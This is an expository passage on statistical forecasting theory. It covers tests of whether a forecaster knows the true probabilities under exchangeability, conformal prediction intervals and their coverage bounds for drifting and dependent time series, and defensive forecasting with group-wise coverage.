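Suppose a test ends after a fixed number of trials and, whatever the source of the results, passes anyone who states the true probabilities, except with some small chance of error. Such a test can't reliably expose an ignorant forecaster, even if it checks more than calibration. If an opponent had to reveal the source first, the forecaster could copy its probabilities and would be very likely to pass. By the minimax argument, there is therefore a randomized strategy that makes a forecaster who doesn't know the source almost as likely to pass. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories*, trace this result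 to a 2003 paper by Sandroni.

They then consider the case where the tester and the expert both know that the source is exchangeable, and the expert claims to know its mixing distribution μ. If the test has to end, an expert who doesn't know μ can still pass, even when all the forecasts must come from an exchangeable distribution. This is partly because the tester can't demand good forecasts from the start. For the coin from the bag, even someone who knows μ gives heads a probability of 0.5 on the first toss and has to learn the coin's bias from the results.

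With an endless record, a test can separate them. The tester learns θ exactly from the frequency of heads. The tester also learns μ, the distribution from which the expert says θ was drawn, because the forecasts determine the probability that the expert gave to every initial stretch of the record. These probabilities fix the moments of μ, which determine μ, as in the uniqueness proof for de Finetti's theorem.

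Sandroni and Shmaya construct a test from these two facts. An expert who states the true μ passes with probability one, while no ignorant strategy is guaranteed to pass. An ignorant strategy is certain to fail for most μ, though "most" is meant in a topological sense, which they admit is a poor guide to actual odds. If the source had to be i.i.d., the test could simply require the expert to state the same probability on every trial and match the long-run frequency exactly.

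Both conditions are necessary. Even an endless record is not enough if the source can be anything and the test considers only the results and the forecasts actually made. A tester who also asks what the expert would have forecast after other results can do better.

Exchangeability thus makes it possible in principle to recognise an expert's knowledge, which no amount of data would allow without it. But this requires an endless record, which nobody has. Even a million trials are not enough, though they would determine θ very precisely. In practice it makes more sense to compare experts by their Brier scores, as Foster and Hart recommend, than to ask whether each one passes a test.

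### Prediction intervals from ranks

A forecaster who wants to give a range for the next result instead of a probability can use conformal prediction. It computes the range from the ranks of past errors, and its usual guarantee depends on exchangeability.

Suppose a fixed method has predicted the temperature on nine days, and we have recorded the size of each error. Our interval for the tenth day is the prediction plus or minus the largest of the nine errors. If all ten errors are exchangeable and no two are equal, the tenth is equally likely to have any rank, as in the conformal tests, so the interval contains the actual temperature with probability 9/10.

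For n past errors and a target coverage of 1 − α, the method uses the kth smallest error, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. With 99 errors and a target of 90%, this is the 90th smallest. The errors can have any distribution, and the predictions can be poor, although poor predictions make the intervals wide. Forecasters who have to train the prediction method usually use "split" conformal prediction, which trains it on the first part of the data and records errors only on the rest.

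The guarantee depends only on the ranks of the errors, so the errors don't have to be independent. If they all come from one thermometer of unknown accuracy, they are dependent in the same way as tosses of the coin from the bag, and the guarantee still holds exactly. But if the errors grow steadily over time, each new one is the largest so far, and a 90% interval misses the outcome every time.

Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability*, bounded the damage in less extreme cases. Imagine exchanging the new result with result k in the series, and let d_k be the largest change this makes to the probability of any event. For ordinary conformal prediction with a fixed method,

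coverage ≥ 1 − α − (d_1 + d_2 + … + d_n)/(n+1)

where coverage is the probability that the interval contains the new result. The proof is short. Call an error too large if its rank among all n+1 errors is above the cutoff. At most a fraction α of the errors can be too large. The new error's probability of being too large is at most d_k more than that of error k, and averaging over all n+1 positions gives the bound.

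The bound works well for slow drift. Suppose results are independent and the probability of any event changes by at most 0.0005 from one day to the next. Then d_k is at most 0.001 times the number of days between result k and the new one. With a hundred past errors, one per day, the average in the bound is at most 0.05, so a 90% interval has coverage of at least 85%.

### Intervals for dependent data

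This bound is much less useful for a series with strong dependence between neighbouring values. If temperatures change slowly, swapping today's with one from last winter leaves two obvious jumps in the record, so d_k is large. In *Predictive inference for time series*, Barber and Pananjady (2025) explain why split conformal intervals often work well on such series anyway.

In the first simulation, each error is the sum of the latest t + 1 random shocks, so errors up to t steps apart share some of them. The intervals target 90% coverage and fall short by an amount roughly proportional to t/n, where n is the length of the record, so a long record makes up for strong short-range dependence.

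Their explanation swaps blocks of results instead of single results. They remove τ consecutive results from the series and swap the two remaining pieces. The order within each piece stays the same, so this creates no jumps between neighbours. If the pieces are nearly independent and the series is stationary, the rearranged series has nearly the same probabilities as the original. The new error is then about as likely to be too large as an earlier one, and leaving out τ errors barely changes the cutoff.

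Let β(τ) measure the dependence that remains across a gap of τ results. It is the largest error in the probability of any event from treating the results before the gap as independent of those after it. For a stationary series and a fixed prediction method that doesn't use earlier results, the loss of coverage is at most

τ/(n+1) + 2β(τ)

for whichever τ makes this smallest. In the simulation, β(t) is zero, so the loss is at most t/(n+1). With t = 10 and a thousand past errors, this is about one percentage point. An earlier bound by Oliveira and colleagues was of the order of √(t/n), or about ten points. The new one can't be improved by much, since for a 90% target some stationary series lose at least 22% of the amount it allows.

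Methods that use recent results to predict the next can make errors that depend on each other, even if the results are exchangeable. For example, if each day's forecast is the previous day's temperature, each temperature affects two successive errors. Using the last L results adds about L/n to the possible loss. Training the method on the start of the same series adds another term, because the first recorded errors may depend on the training data. Both additions are small when the record is long compared with L and with the range over which results depend on each other.

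Barber and Pananjady also show that dependence can't make the intervals much too wide on average. But all these results concern average coverage, which can be right even if the intervals fail for long periods. Suppose 5% of days fall in turbulent spells, when every forecast error is larger than any on a calm day. A 90% interval based on a long record will then contain about 95% of outcomes on calm days and none during turbulent spells.

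Methods that adjust their intervals after each result can guarantee the right long-run coverage on any sequence, but useless forecasts can also achieve that coverage. Perdomo and Recht consider a forecaster who must state a limit that the result stays below on 90% of days. The forecaster can do this without any data by stating infinity on nine days out of ten and minus infinity on the tenth. They therefore extend defensive forecasting so that the right proportion also holds within chosen groups of days. This requires a little randomness in the forecasts, and results whose probabilities are not too concentrated on single values. The forecaster also has to define the groups using information available before each result, so turbulent days can form a group only if they can be identified in advance.
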